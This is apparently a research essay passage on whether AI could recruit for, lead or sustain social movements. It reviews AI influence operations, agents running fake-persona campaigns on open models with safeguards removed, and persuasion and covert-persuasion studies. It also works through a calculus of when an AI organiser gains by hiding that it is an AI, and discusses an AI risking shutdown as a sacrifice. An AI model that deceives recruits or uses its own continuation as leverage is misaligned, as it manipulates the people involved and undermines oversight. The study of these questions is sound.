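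The operators wanted the personas to become familiar members of political communities over many months, rather than to go viral. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* recounts that Anthropic concluded investigators needed new ways to evaluate operations based on "relationship building and community integration". The paper proposes a framework that considers individual conversations between people and AI and how far an operation has worked its way into a community, both of which matter more to recruitment than the number of views.

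Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes nine more operations and grades eight of them on the Breakout Scale: one in Category One, three in Category Two, three in Category Three and one in Category Four. Most of the content drew little or no real engagement.

A Kenyan operation came closest to classic astroturfing. Its operator asked Claude for tweets in batches of 50 and told it to make them look like spontaneous public opinion. Some praised a minister for stopping a rise in electricity prices. Anthropic placed the campaign in Category One and concluded that it had not reached or influenced any real people. The operator also used this method to advertise shops.

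Larger operations did only slightly better. A French advertising agency set up about 70 fake news sites and more than 250 fake accounts to comment on their articles. The sites published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, but hardly anyone responded. A Turkish company's platform for Malaysian elections managed about 1,000 fake accounts and let its users choose how many artificial views a politician's posts should receive. One request was for a million views for the prime minister's account. A client who saw the view counts could easily mistake the platform's own activity for popularity.

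The Category Four operation spread its content through a radio station in the Central African Republic that already had listeners. Across all nine cases, Anthropic found the widest real reach where state media distributed the content. AI had made the content cheaper to produce, but the audience came from the outlets that carried it.

OpenAI similarly concluded in February 2026 that the use of AI was not the decisive factor in how many views posts received. In the operations it examined, some AI-generated posts received tens of thousands of views, while others from the same batch received almost none.

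OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a later case, in which accounts probably run from China posed as Americans angry that AI data centres were raising their electricity bills. Many Americans really are worried about this, so the operators did not have to invent a grievance, and they also linked to real news stories. But OpenAI found no evidence that the campaign had spread meaningfully beyond its own activity, and concluded that it had gained little real engagement. OpenAI has an interest in how people see opposition to data centres, but a company trying to discredit that opposition would have had more reason to exaggerate the campaign's success than to play it down.

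The companies' evidence has two other weaknesses. Anthropic bans operators it finds, sometimes before they can build an audience, so its bans partly explain some of the failures. It also cannot see what happens to content that operators post elsewhere, so it depends on platforms and outside researchers to find out.

### Campaigns that agents ran themselves

In most of those cases, people still made the main decisions and used AI to write. In September 2026, The New York Times reported on campaigns in which agents did nearly everything. The article, reprinted as *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* (2026), cites American officials and security researchers who had investigated the campaigns.

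The operators downloaded Chinese open models, usually turned off the safeguards, and used the models to run hundreds of agents. The agents opened fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok, filled them with political posts and co-ordinated their messages. Officials said this was one of the first times agents based on Chinese models had handled every stage of an influence campaign. Investigators traced the Chinese and Iranian campaigns to state-backed groups and two others to private companies in Israel.

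Meta had noticed the same change in August. It called the experiments a "technically significant development" and said it had identified Iranian and Israeli campaigns that used AI, but gave no details.

The officials also called the agents' campaigns crude. The Iranian campaign, active in the first half of 2026, presented its accounts as ordinary people in large American cities. The accounts shared memes, criticised the Republican Party, tagged journalists and politicians, and had nearly 80,000 followers.

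The 80,000 followers were a real audience if most of them were people, but following an account takes one tap. If they donated at the Save Darfur group's rate of 0.24 per cent, about 190 of them would give money. They also thought they were following other Americans, so some of those 190 would presumably leave when they learned they weren't.

One of the Israeli campaigns, by a company called IntelEye, posted both for and against Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu before a national election. IntelEye denied running influence campaigns and said it had been testing how people could misuse models with weak safeguards. Its co-founder, Maor Sellek, told the Times that the company had bought 10,000 accounts for its agents to use, but that only about 1,000 worked. The Jerusalem Post's *NYT* reports that Sellek considered the comments the agents posted to increase engagement not very successful. A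 company accused of manipulation has reason to play down its results, but a 90 per cent failure rate among the accounts suggests that agents have trouble even operating working accounts.

Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, summarised in *Agentic Influence Campaigns*, are consistent with this. The model, which the company has since replaced with more capable versions, needed substantial human direction for most steps and could not manage a network of personas effectively by itself. The version with full safety training refused the tasks from the start. Operators who use open models with the safeguards removed do not face such refusals, and newer models may be able to run a campaign without substantial human direction.

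People chose the goal in all of these campaigns, but agents can now carry out every step of astroturfing, at least badly. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, an October essay reviewing the year's cases, DiResta (2026) accepts that generative AI can increase the quantity and improve the quality of foreign influence campaigns, but treats their effect on public opinion as an open question.

### Does past failure predict future failure?

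There are three reasons, some stronger than others, to doubt that fake campaigns are ineffective and that AI ones would be too.

The first is that human operators were expensive and often careless. One Spamouflage video had the headline "Humanitariandisaster,theU S epidemiccontinuestodeteriorate". A current language model would have written a better one, and could have replied to every comment in the viewer's language. *IO Factory* (2026), which simulates influence campaigns, argues that generative AI turns them from occasional bursts of propaganda into systems that can act persistently.

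But the cases from 2025 and 2026 already test part of this argument. The French agency's 8,913 articles were fluent and the Kenyan tweets sounded natural enough, yet almost nobody responded, so bad writing was evidently not the main obstacle. These operators mostly used AI to produce more content, when people already have far more than they can read. Few used it to hold long conversations with individuals, which AI has also made cheap and which human operators could never afford on a large scale.

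The second reason is that successful operations may go undetected. Suppose sponsors ran 100 operations and 10 won a real following. If investigators exposed half of the failures but only one of the ten successes, the public record would contain 45 failures and one success. The apparent success rate would be about 2 per cent, when the true rate was 10 per cent.

Nobody knows the real numbers, and the bias could run the other way. Nimmo observed that journalists tend to notice operations once they reach Category Three, so investigators may miss more of the small failures. A large movement could not stay hidden, although its founder might. The record does seem incomplete and slow to appear. The net neutrality fraud took two years to reach the press and four to appear in an official report. AI companies see only what people do with their own models, so no provider sees what someone does with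 an open model on private hardware.

The third and most important reason is that most of these operations never tried to build a membership. The Internet Research Agency wanted to help one candidate and deepen divisions. It staged some rallies but didn't need a lasting organisation. Broadband for America wanted a large number to show a regulator. The French agency took whichever side its clients paid for. IntelEye's agents both supported and opposed the same prime minister in one election, so there was no single movement for people to join.

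Eady and colleagues found that 1 per cent of users saw most of the Russian posts, and that strong Republicans saw far more than anyone else. That is a poor result for a sponsor trying to change minds, but it would suit an organiser looking for a few hundred committed volunteers, because the posts repeatedly reached people who already agreed. The study did not ask about volunteering or donating, so its null result does not show whether such posts can recruit volunteers.

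So the failures are good evidence about flooding platforms with posts, but much weaker evidence about recruiting. The firms Walker studied show that sponsors can recruit when they try, although those firms employ people to do it and identify real citizens who already agree. There is no published case of an AI running a campaign to recruit real supporters.

One operation in Anthropic's September report does come close. Anthropic linked it to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an exiled opposition group. The operators had an AI agent study about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, imitate his style and hold live political conversations with his contacts. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts did not realise an AI was involved. The operators also compiled profiles of people inside Iran, with their political views and any arrests.

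This was a Category Two operation on the Breakout Scale, below the Bangladeshi network of invented news videos, which Anthropic placed in Category Three. But it recruited the way movements usually have, through messages from people the recruits already knew. The Mojahedin also had an existing organisation for recruits to join. Anthropic did not report whether any of the contacts later did anything for the group. The number who did would be better evidence of an AI's ability to build a movement than the follower counts of all the other campaigns.

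## Would people trust an AI organiser?

The Iranian activist's contacts had a reason to answer the AI agent because they thought they were talking to someone they knew. An AI organiser that approached people under its own name or an invented one would have to earn their trust from scratch.

Supporters of a movement can trust a message, an organiser's promise or each other. Suppose an organiser tells a supporter called Dana that a company will delete a model in March. If Dana believes it, she trusts the message. The organiser then asks her to buy an $80 train ticket to a protest and promises to refund her. If she buys the ticket, she trusts the promise. At the protest, Dana and four others sit down in front of the company's doors, where the police may arrest them, and each relies on the others not to leave. The riskiest kinds of activism depend on this trust among members.

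Researchers have often tested whether people believe an AI's messages. They have also tested whether people rely on an AI's promises, but only with small stakes, and they have hardly studied whether people would take risks together in a group that an AI organised.

### People believe what AI tells them

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes four experiments, involving 6,923 participants, in which AI models competed with human persuaders. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. A comparison group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The human persuaders included ordinary people, the best performers from a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers, and 56 elite debaters,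 four of them world champions.

The debaters chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved people 8.3 points further than the comparison chat did, while the AI models moved them about 12.9 points.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after the conversation. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, more than three times the 6.6-pence increase achieved by professional canvassers. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for the same charity, but in the experiment they typed rather than talking to people in person.

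The AI seems to have won mainly by saying more. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Participants were also poor at noticing false claims, so proven reliability was not why they believed the AI.

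An organiser could not rely on one good conversation to keep a member for a year, because most of the persuasive effect wore off. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after the policy conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, participants received another £1, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much of it they donated.

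Movements also need people to act, and AI can prompt at least small actions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. Conversations with AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The increase came mostly from people who already sympathised. This is useful to an organiser because many sympathisers never act. But AI may be worse at deepening their convictions. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* found that conversations with AI made people less confident in their political views for up to 21 days, but did not make them more confident when the AI tried to increase their confidence.

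### Covert persuasion in everyday use

Participants in these experiments were paid to have the conversation. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They built a general-purpose assistant, had 3,160 American voters use it for four weeks, and then randomly divided the voters into three groups for another eight weeks. One group's chatbot covertly argued against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and one of them ended with a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against the user's view.

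Eight weeks of covert argument moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by about 1 percentage point, with an uncertainty range that includes zero. The single open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a more sensitive scale, the covert effect was statistically significant but only about a tenth as large as the open one.

One reason is that 40 per cent of the covert group never came across the subject, even after the researchers added features to encourage conversations about the economy. The chatbot's remarks also had little effect on people who did see them. Velez and colleagues estimate that receiving at least one covert argument moved people about a fifth as far as the open conversation did. They cancelled a planned follow-up because the covert effect was small, so the experiment does not show how long either effect lasted.

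An AI organiser that controlled a popular chatbot would therefore gain little by hinting at AI rights in conversations about unrelated topics, such as recipes. It would do better to argue openly, but then people would have to choose to have that conversation. They are more likely to do so if they trust the organiser, or at least don't mind that it is an AI.

### Does it matter that the organiser is an AI?

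Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues did not tell participants whether they were talking to a person or a machine. Other researchers did tell them, and their results depend on what they measured.

Knowing that an argument comes from an AI does little to weaken it. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that represented a campaign. The chatbot moved opinions by 12.6 points out of 100 without a label, and by 13.1 with a prominent label saying it was an AI. Almost everyone realised it was an AI, including 98 to 99 per cent of the people who saw no label. *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment on more than 1,500 Americans in which labels on written messages also made little difference.

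Revealing the chatbot's purpose made a much larger difference. A third group in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment saw the AI label together with the chatbot's instructions to persuade people and hide that it was doing so. The chatbot's effect fell by half, to 6.3 points. These participants also judged the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it. An organiser that admits to being an AI but hides who instructed it, and why, would still risk losing influence if the instructions leaked.

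People can also disapprove of an AI organiser without avoiding it. For *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026), Jungherr and Rauchfleisch asked 3,600 people in the United States and Britain to imagine that a campaign wanted to discuss an issue they cared about. People found the approach less acceptable and thought worse of the organisation behind it, by about half a point on a seven-point scale, if they would be talking to an AI rather than a person, but their willingness to take part did not change. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), warnings that a chatbot was flattering its users lowered trust in it but had little effect on whether people followed its advice.

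The penalty is clearer when an organiser asks for sympathy or money. Niu, Wang and colleagues found in *AI helps until you say it does* that fundraising letters written with AI increased donations as much as letters written by people, but the increase disappeared when readers learned that AI had been involved. Even a human-written letter lost its effect if an AI had edited it. A plea for help may work partly because readers think the sender cares, whereas the soundness of an argument doesn't depend on who makes it.

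Scimex's *AI chatbots can be comforting, but only if we think they're human* reports that, in experiments on emotional support with more than 6,000 participants, people found AI-written replies more empathetic when they thought a person had written them. But Zakary Tormala and colleagues found people more open to opposing political views when they thought the messenger was an AI, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business' *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* An organiser known to be an AI might therefore get a fairer hearing from opponents than a human activist would.

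### Relying on an AI's promises

Dana could lose $80 if the organiser breaks its promise, whereas a person who believes a false message may lose nothing. Economists study this kind of trust with the Trust Game. *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games* (2026) uses the game because one player chooses to take a risk based on what they expect another player to do. In a typical version, one player sends $10 to another, the experimenter triples it to $30, and the second player decides how much to send back. Sending the money makes sense only if the first player expects at least $10 in return.

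People appear to trust an AI player less than a human one in experimental games. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025) summarises experiments by Dvorak and colleagues in which players became less trusting, less cooperative and less fair when they learned that the other player was GPT, OpenAI's language model. However, a stranger in a game has no record of keeping promises. An AI organiser that had refunded everyone's tickets for the last three protests, as promised, might be trusted more than a new human organiser.

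Members also rely on an organiser to recognise their work. In *Algorithm Aversion in Prosocial Tasks*, Abel, Dawi and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,491 American volunteers to write fundraising messages for a food charity. Volunteers with little commitment to the cause put 11 to 14 per cent less effort into their work when they expected an AI, rather than people, to evaluate it. Strongly committed volunteers worked just as hard in both cases. An AI organiser might therefore keep a movement's core members working hard but get less effort from its more numerous casual helpers.

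A charity could test more directly whether people rely on an AI's promises by randomly assigning its volunteers either a human coordinator or one openly identified as an AI. Both coordinators would send the same messages, asking volunteers to pay for a train ticket and promising a refund, and the charity would count how many volunteers bought the ticket. To test whether members trust each other, it could assign volunteers to teams of five for a job that fails unless all five turn up.

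### The secret experiment on Reddit

In the best-known case of people learning that they had been arguing with disguised AI, University of Zurich researchers posted AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to challenge it. The researchers used dozens of accounts from November 2024 to March 2025 without telling anyone. Willison (2025), in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*, notes that people reviewed the comments before they went up.

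The AI accounts left more than 1,700 comments on Reddit, according to Live Science's *AI researchers ran a secret experiment on Reddit users*. Some accounts posed as people with relevant experience, including a male rape victim, a domestic violence counsellor and a black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. Another AI searched users' profiles so the replies could suit each person.

The forum's moderators found out about the experiment only when the researchers told them, and they informed members on 26 April 2025. They objected mainly to the deception. They wrote that people had not come to the forum "to discuss their views with AI or to be experimented upon" (Engadget, *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments*, 2025). Reddit's chief lawyer called the experiment "improper and highly unethical" and said the company was considering legal action (404 Media,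 *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*). The researchers decided not to publish their results. The university stood by its approval of the study but gave the lead researcher a warning (Retraction Watch, *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, 2025).

The accounts stayed disguised for four months in a forum full of people who enjoy finding flaws in arguments. When the deception ended, people were angry at those responsible. But the moderators and Reddit's lawyers were not followers of the fake accounts, and nobody had joined anything. The case shows how people who protect a community react to a disguised AI, but not whether members would leave a movement after learning that an organiser they had worked with for a year was an AI.

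### Should an AI organiser disguise itself?

An AI organiser could avoid the penalties for being an AI by posing as a person, and it might do this very well. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), a study of how AI could be used in romance scams, found that participants trusted a disguised AI chat partner more than a human one, and that 46 per cent did as it asked. Of 22 participants, 20 could tell which partner was the AI, but only after the researchers revealed that there was one.

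Suppose an AI organiser would lose a share *a* of its potential members by admitting that it is an AI. If it hides this, there is a chance *q* that someone eventually exposes it, after which a share *s* of its members stay. An open organiser keeps 1 − *a* of its potential members and a disguised one can expect to keep 1 − *q*(1 − *s*), so disguise keeps more members only if *q*(1 − *s*) is smaller than *a*.

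Suppose an AI organiser recruits 20 per cent fewer people if it discloses that it is an AI. In a one-week petition drive with a 10 per cent chance of exposure, hiding this would leave it with more members on average, even if everyone left on finding out. But a 5 per cent monthly chance of exposure becomes about 71 per cent over two years, and hiding it would then leave more members on average only if more than 72 per cent stayed after finding out. These figures are invented, but they show why disguise suits a short campaign better than a movement.

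The experiments suggest that how much an organiser loses by disclosing that it is an AI depends on the request. The loss may be close to zero when it asks only for a conversation, and large when it asks for a donation. The formula also leaves out some of the harm from being found out. New recruits may stay away, and members who discover that their organiser was fake may start to doubt that other members are real. Dana would be less willing to risk arrest beside four people if she had met two of them only online. A movement for AI interests would suffer more than most, because its opponents could cite the deception as evidence that AI systems should not have more freedom.

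Evidence on how many sincere members stay after such a discovery is mostly anecdotal. In 1967 the magazine *Ramparts* revealed that the CIA had secretly funded the US National Student Association for years, without most members' knowledge. The association broke with the agency and carried on until 1978, when it merged with another student group. The British poet Stephen Spender resigned as an editor of *Encounter*, which the CIA had also funded, but the magazine continued for more than twenty years.

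So a group can survive the exposure of a hidden sponsor. But students had founded the association before the CIA began funding it, and its members had their own reasons to meet. A group whose members knew one another only through a disguised AI would have much less left once the AI was exposed. Neither case shows how many individuals quit, which is what a disguised organiser would most need to know.

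### Why people trust organisers who have something to lose

Human organisers often show their sincerity by giving something up. Economists call this a costly signal, and it works when a sincere person would make the sacrifice but a pretender would not. Suppose a company secretly pays someone $500 to pose as an activist. A sincere activist might accept a night in jail for the cause, but the pretender would probably want more than $500 for it, so someone who spends the night in jail is more likely to be sincere. Losing wages in a strike works the same way, as does risking a reputation. A local teacher who puts her name to an unpopular campaign will still have to live in the town if it turns out to be a sham.

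These signals can mislead when someone else funds the person giving them. Mark Kennedy, a British police officer, spent about seven years among environmental activists under a false name, and police arrested him along with them. But few sponsors are willing to fund an infiltrator for that long.

An AI organiser cannot go to jail or lose wages, and if it ruins its reputation it may be able to start again under another name. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch suggest that people may see a machine that tries to persuade them as having no "social skin in the game". An AI would be asking Dana to take a risk it cannot share, while the human organiser sitting beside her faces the same police officers she does.

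An AI organiser might be able to risk being shut down or retrained, for example by publicly criticising the company that runs it. But this is a sacrifice only if the AI has an interest in continuing as it is, which many people doubt. They would also suspect that someone had told it to take the risk. Taking the risk would mainly impress people who already believe that AI systems have interests. Those people are likely recruits for an AI rights campaign, so it could help to build a small core of supporters, but it would do little to win over anyone else.

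A better option for an AI would be to give up control. Before asking anyone to travel, it could put the money for refunds in an account that only a human treasurer can use. It could also publish its instructions and give elected members the power to replace it. These steps are closer to guarantees than to sacrifices. They would reassure people who think the AI feels nothing, because they limit what it can do whatever its motives are. Human members would still have to make the sacrifices. If the first ten risked arrest, they might persuade others in a way the AI could not, but those people would then be trusting the ten members rather than the AI.

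### Could a companion chatbot earn more trust?

Almost all of these experiments involve an AI that people have just met. Someone who has talked to a companion chatbot every night for a year has a different kind of relationship with it. Attachment to GPT-4o showed that such a relationship can matter enough for people to campaign over it. The user also already knows that the companion is an AI, so any loss of trust from learning this would have happened long ago.

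Short experiments show that people can feel close to a partner they know is an AI. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (2026), by Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, students spent 15 minutes exchanging answers to personal questions with a partner whose replies the researchers had prepared in advance. Telling students that the partner was an AI lowered their average rating of closeness from 4.17 to 3.72, but they still felt closer to it than at the start. The researchers generated the AI replies in February 2024 with PaLM 2, an older Google model, and current models may do better. People may also like an AI's support more than they expect. In *Do people want empathy from AI?*, most participants preferred to receive empathy from a person, but those who chose an AI rated its response more highly.

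The experiment by Velez and colleagues gives some reason for doubt. Its participants had used the chatbot for weeks before it began arguing with them, and its arguments still had little effect. But they used it as an assistant, for tasks such as planning trips, and it made only passing remarks about a policy. A companion that said it was afraid of being deleted and asked for help would be making a personal request, to a user who might care about it deeply. Researchers have not tested how often people would agree to help.

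Users might feel betrayed if they learned that a company or another AI had told their companion to ask. Even the mild arguments in Velez and colleagues' experiment made people slightly more likely to see the chatbot as biased and slightly less willing to keep using it. A companion's request would probably be most persuasive if it arose without instructions, as seems to have happened with many spiral personas, but then no orchestrator would be directing it.

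A thousand users may each trust their own AI companion completely and have no reason to trust one another. A companion could introduce its user to others nearby, and the user might give its recommendation more weight than a stranger's invitation. The users would then have to find out for themselves whether the others keep their promises.

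## Could an AI lead a movement and keep it going?

A thousand people who each trust their own chatbot need someone to bring them together and keep them together after the first defeat. Marshall Ganz, who organised with Cesar Chavez's farm workers for 16 years and now teaches at Harvard, defines leadership as taking responsibility for helping others achieve a shared purpose when the outcome is uncertain.

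AI tools already do some of this work for human movements. But no AI is known to have led a movement for any length of time, and the AIs put forward as political leaders won very little support. The most likely arrangement is a group of human leaders with an AI adviser, which would make it hard to tell who is in charge.

Leaders matter more at some stages of a movement than at others. In *When Do Leaders Matter?* (2006), Sharon Erickson Nepstad and Clifford Bob examined leaders' influence when a movement mobilises the people with the grievance, when it seeks outside allies, and when the authorities repress it. They argued that effective leaders have "leadership capital", which includes knowledge and skills, ties inside and outside the community, and personal prestige. An AI has plenty of knowledge and could use its members' ties. Prestige would be harder to get, because people usually earn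 it by what they have done or suffered.

### Setting strategy and telling the story

In *Why David Sometimes Wins* (2009), Ganz concluded that Chavez's small union succeeded in organising California's farm workers in the 1960s, where richer unions had failed, because its leaders were more motivated, knew the workers' communities better and argued openly about tactics. In 1966, their discussion of how to put pressure on Schenley, a drinks company that owned vineyards, turned an idea for a protest march into a 300-mile Lenten pilgrimage to the state capital, due to arrive on Easter Sunday. Schenley recognised the union before the marchers got there.

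An AI would probably know the history of every famous march, and activists already use this kind of knowledge. In *Using AI Now to Improve Movements' Effectiveness*, Guevara recommends asking a model which past movements resemble one's own, what a plan is missing and why it might fail. *AI for Democracy Movements* (Chenoweth, Cebul and Lian, 2026) suggests that organisers could also rehearse a plan by having a model respond as the government would. The report summarises a workshop of organisers, technologists and researchers, who agreed that people should keep responsibility for strategy, partly because models may not know enough about local circumstances.

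A model can easily write a campaign plan, but nobody has shown that an AI can direct a movement's strategy for months against an opponent who keeps adapting. One reason is that few movements have tried it. Chenoweth observed in *The AI and Democracy Movements Workshop* that movements had been slower than governments and companies to adopt AI tools.

Leaders also have to tell a story that members recognise as their own. Ganz teaches organisers to combine a story of self, about why the speaker cares, with a story of us, about what the listeners share, and a story of now, about why they must act. An AI can draft all three for a human speaker, but it would have difficulty telling a story of self on its own behalf. A farm worker can explain why she cares by describing her mother's injured hands. An AI can truthfully say that its maker will retire it in March, but listeners also have to believe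 that it minds being retired.

Chenoweth and colleagues warn that supporters can be driven away by material that seems fake, and point to the public backlash against AI-made adverts for McDonald's and Coca-Cola. But organisers at the workshop who had used chatbots for outreach were surprised by how many people responded warmly even though they knew they were talking to a machine. The organisers suspected that people liked getting an answer, which they never get from a mass email.

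### Turning supporters into leaders

Hahrie Han's *How Organizations Develop Activists* (2014) compares local chapters of two American associations to find out why some were much more active than others. Han distinguishes mobilising from organising, and finds that the most active chapters did both. Mobilisers make it easy for as many people as possible to act, without trying to change how motivated they are. Organisers give people responsibility, have them work with others and coach them, so that some become leaders who recruit more people. For example, a mobiliser might email a petition to 5,000 members, while an organiser might ask one member to run a petition stall, find four helpers and talk afterwards about how it went.

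Movements now use AI tools mostly for mobilising. Chenoweth and colleagues describe chatbots that adapt an appeal to each person's replies and then check whether people have done what they said they would. AI can also help with organising. It can write training materials, and it could coach every member individually, which no human organiser has time to do. But we don't know whether people coached by an AI go on to lead others.

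AI could also make it harder for members to become leaders. Chenoweth and colleagues point out that activists may need practice at routine tasks to learn how to organise, so automating those tasks could leave a movement with fewer skilled organisers. Human leaders are often tempted to do everything themselves, but they eventually run out of time and have to ask for help, which an AI leader might never need to do. Counting the meetings that members planned and chaired without the AI would be a simple way to check whether it was developing leaders.

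### Disputes, negotiations and mistakes

Some experimental evidence suggests that AI can help people settle disagreements. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues had a model write statements meant to win broad agreement in small British discussion groups. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time. But they were discussing public policy with strangers. A movement's worst disputes are often about money or whether to expel someone's friend, and the losing side has to accept the outcome and stay in the movement.

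Negotiating with opponents depends even more on authority. Walmart has used a chatbot to agree payment terms with suppliers, so AI can handle some bargaining. Suppliers could rely on the chatbot's offers because Walmart would honour them. If an AI leader offered to end a boycott in return for a model's preservation, the company would want to know whether the members would stop.

Leaders also have to answer for their mistakes. Suppose an AI tells members that a march has a permit when it doesn't, and police arrest forty of them. The AI can apologise, but it cannot pay their fines or lose its career. Stanger and Schneier (2026), in *Humans Have Rights. Machines Do Not*, note that free-speech law presumes a speaker whom others can persuade, shame or jail. They also describe how companies have tried to blame their machines. Air Canada, for example, argued before a tribunal that its customer-service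 chatbot was legally separate from the airline and responsible for itself. The tribunal rejected this and held the airline responsible. The forty members would likewise look for a person or company behind the AI to hold responsible.

### How much support have AI figureheads won?

Denmark's Synthetic Party, founded in 2022 by the artist collective Computer Lars and a non-profit organisation, had a chatbot called Leader Lars as its figurehead. Its programme drew on the writings of fringe parties, and it hoped to represent the roughly 20 per cent of Danes who don't vote. It proposed a basic income of 100,000 kroner a month, more than twice the average Danish salary. Vice reported that the party had collected 11 of the 20,000 signatures it needed to stand in that year's election. Even with enough signatures, the ballot would have listed human members who had promised to carry out the AI's programme.

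The party did not grow afterwards. In the 2024 article *Deep Faking in a Flat Reality?*, party co-founder Asker Bryld Staunæs and Herrie counted 10 signatures and 29 active members on its Discord server. The article suggests that the party used its official status mainly to influence news coverage, and it did attract reporters from several countries. The signature count is therefore weak evidence of how many people a determined AI campaigner could recruit. Staunæs is now helping to develop another AI party for the 2027 mayoral election in Linz, Austria.

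"AI Steve" appeared on a ballot paper in the British general election of July 2024. Steve Endacott, a businessman, stood in Brighton Pavilion and promised that an AI version of himself would talk to voters around the clock. NDTV (2024) reported that the AI could hold up to 10,000 conversations at once. According to Reuters' *Could this AI avatar be elected to the UK parliament?*, the AI would also formulate policies, which 500 human validators would vet.

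AI Steve received 179 of 52,363 votes, or 0.3 per cent, according to UK Parliament's *Election for the constituency of Brighton Pavilion on 4 July 2024*. It came last of eight candidates, 78 votes behind the Official Monster Raving Loony Party, and received fewer votes than the planned number of validators. Endacott had won 487 votes as a Conservative in a 2022 council election, according to Euronews (2024), although a major party's name helps a lot by itself. Candidates had to be adults with a qualifying citizenship, so Endacott himself stood and would have taken the seat.

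Truth Terminal attracted much more money than either of these. It is a chatbot that Andy Ayrey, an artist in New Zealand, released on X in 2024 to post jokes and musings about its own existence. It had a few dozen followers until the investor Marc Andreessen found it that summer and, as Helm reports, gave it $50,000 in bitcoin. In October somebody else created a cryptocurrency inspired by its posts, called Goatseus Maximus. Truth Terminal endorsed the coin, whose market value reached $450 million, according to Blockworks. That figure is the price multiplied by the number of coins, so it is far more than buyers had paid. Truth Terminal's share was worth over $1 million.

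People did much of the work here too. Ayrey approved the posts. He told Agnew in the interview *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons* that he chose among the model's possible continuations and steered it towards novelty. He also said that the model's humour had persuaded him to do things on its behalf. CryptoRank reports that people control the wallets and that lawyers looked for ways to assign the assets to Truth Terminal without leaving Ayrey with a huge tax bill.

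Most of the coin's buyers presumably hoped to sell it at a profit, which requires no shared identity or sacrifice for a cause. Ayrey's plans are closer to a campaign for AI interests. In a post quoted by Coinlive, he announced a foundation that would act as a kind of guardian, holding the chatbot's wallets and intellectual property, with the ultimate goal of making the chatbot a "sovereign, independent entity". An AI persona had therefore gained money and a human organisation to protect it within about a year of its release.

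### Two charity appeals by AI agents

The agents in the AI Village had to recruit donors themselves when they raised money for charity in spring 2025 and again a year later. The organisation AI Digest runs the project, giving each agent a computer and letting the public watch the agents work towards a shared goal.

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total raised | $1,984 for two health charities | $510 for Doctors Without Borders |
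| Running time | 30 days, about two hours a day | About three weeks, with a similar total number of hours |
| Could the public chat with the agents? | Yes | No |
| Main audience for promotion | People | Other AI agents |

The 2025 figures come from Tekofsky's *Season 1 Recap*. The second appeal started slowly. One of the agents, Claude Sonnet 4.6 (2026), announced it on the project's first anniversary, and within about a week another agent, Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026), reported $115 from three supporters. The appeal ended with $510 from 17 donors.

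The later models were much more capable and produced far more. AI Digest's *#rest Collaboration Showcase* lists 29 campaign pages, two videos, two games and a poem. The campaign had fewer donors than items. One agent, Claude Opus, joined a small blogging platform for AI agents and wrote 187,270 of its 187,460 comments.

Tekofsky (2026), in *More capable AI, less money raised*, attributes the drop mainly to a smaller human audience, since most donations in 2025 came from people following the agents. The public could no longer join the chat, and an AI-run fundraiser was no longer a novelty. The charity was also different, and the agents now needed approval from AI Digest's staff before contacting people who had not asked to hear from them. The comparison therefore doesn't show that newer agents are worse at raising money, but it does suggest that an audience mattered more than the quality or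 quantity of the agents' work.

The 2026 appeal also shows how the agents handled some of a leader's tasks. For weeks they celebrated beating the previous year's total, which they thought was $232, until a staff member told them it was $1,984. They had spent much of their effort promoting the appeal to other AIs. A supporter called Minuteandone told one agent that it could open a YouTube channel, reported faulty links, suggested making a game, and objected that the automatic thank-you letters felt like lying. The agents often fixed problems within minutes, and they took criticism better than many human leaders do. But in Han's terms, the supporter was developing the agents, and there is no sign that the agents turned any donor into an organiser.

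### What happens when a movement loses its AI leader?

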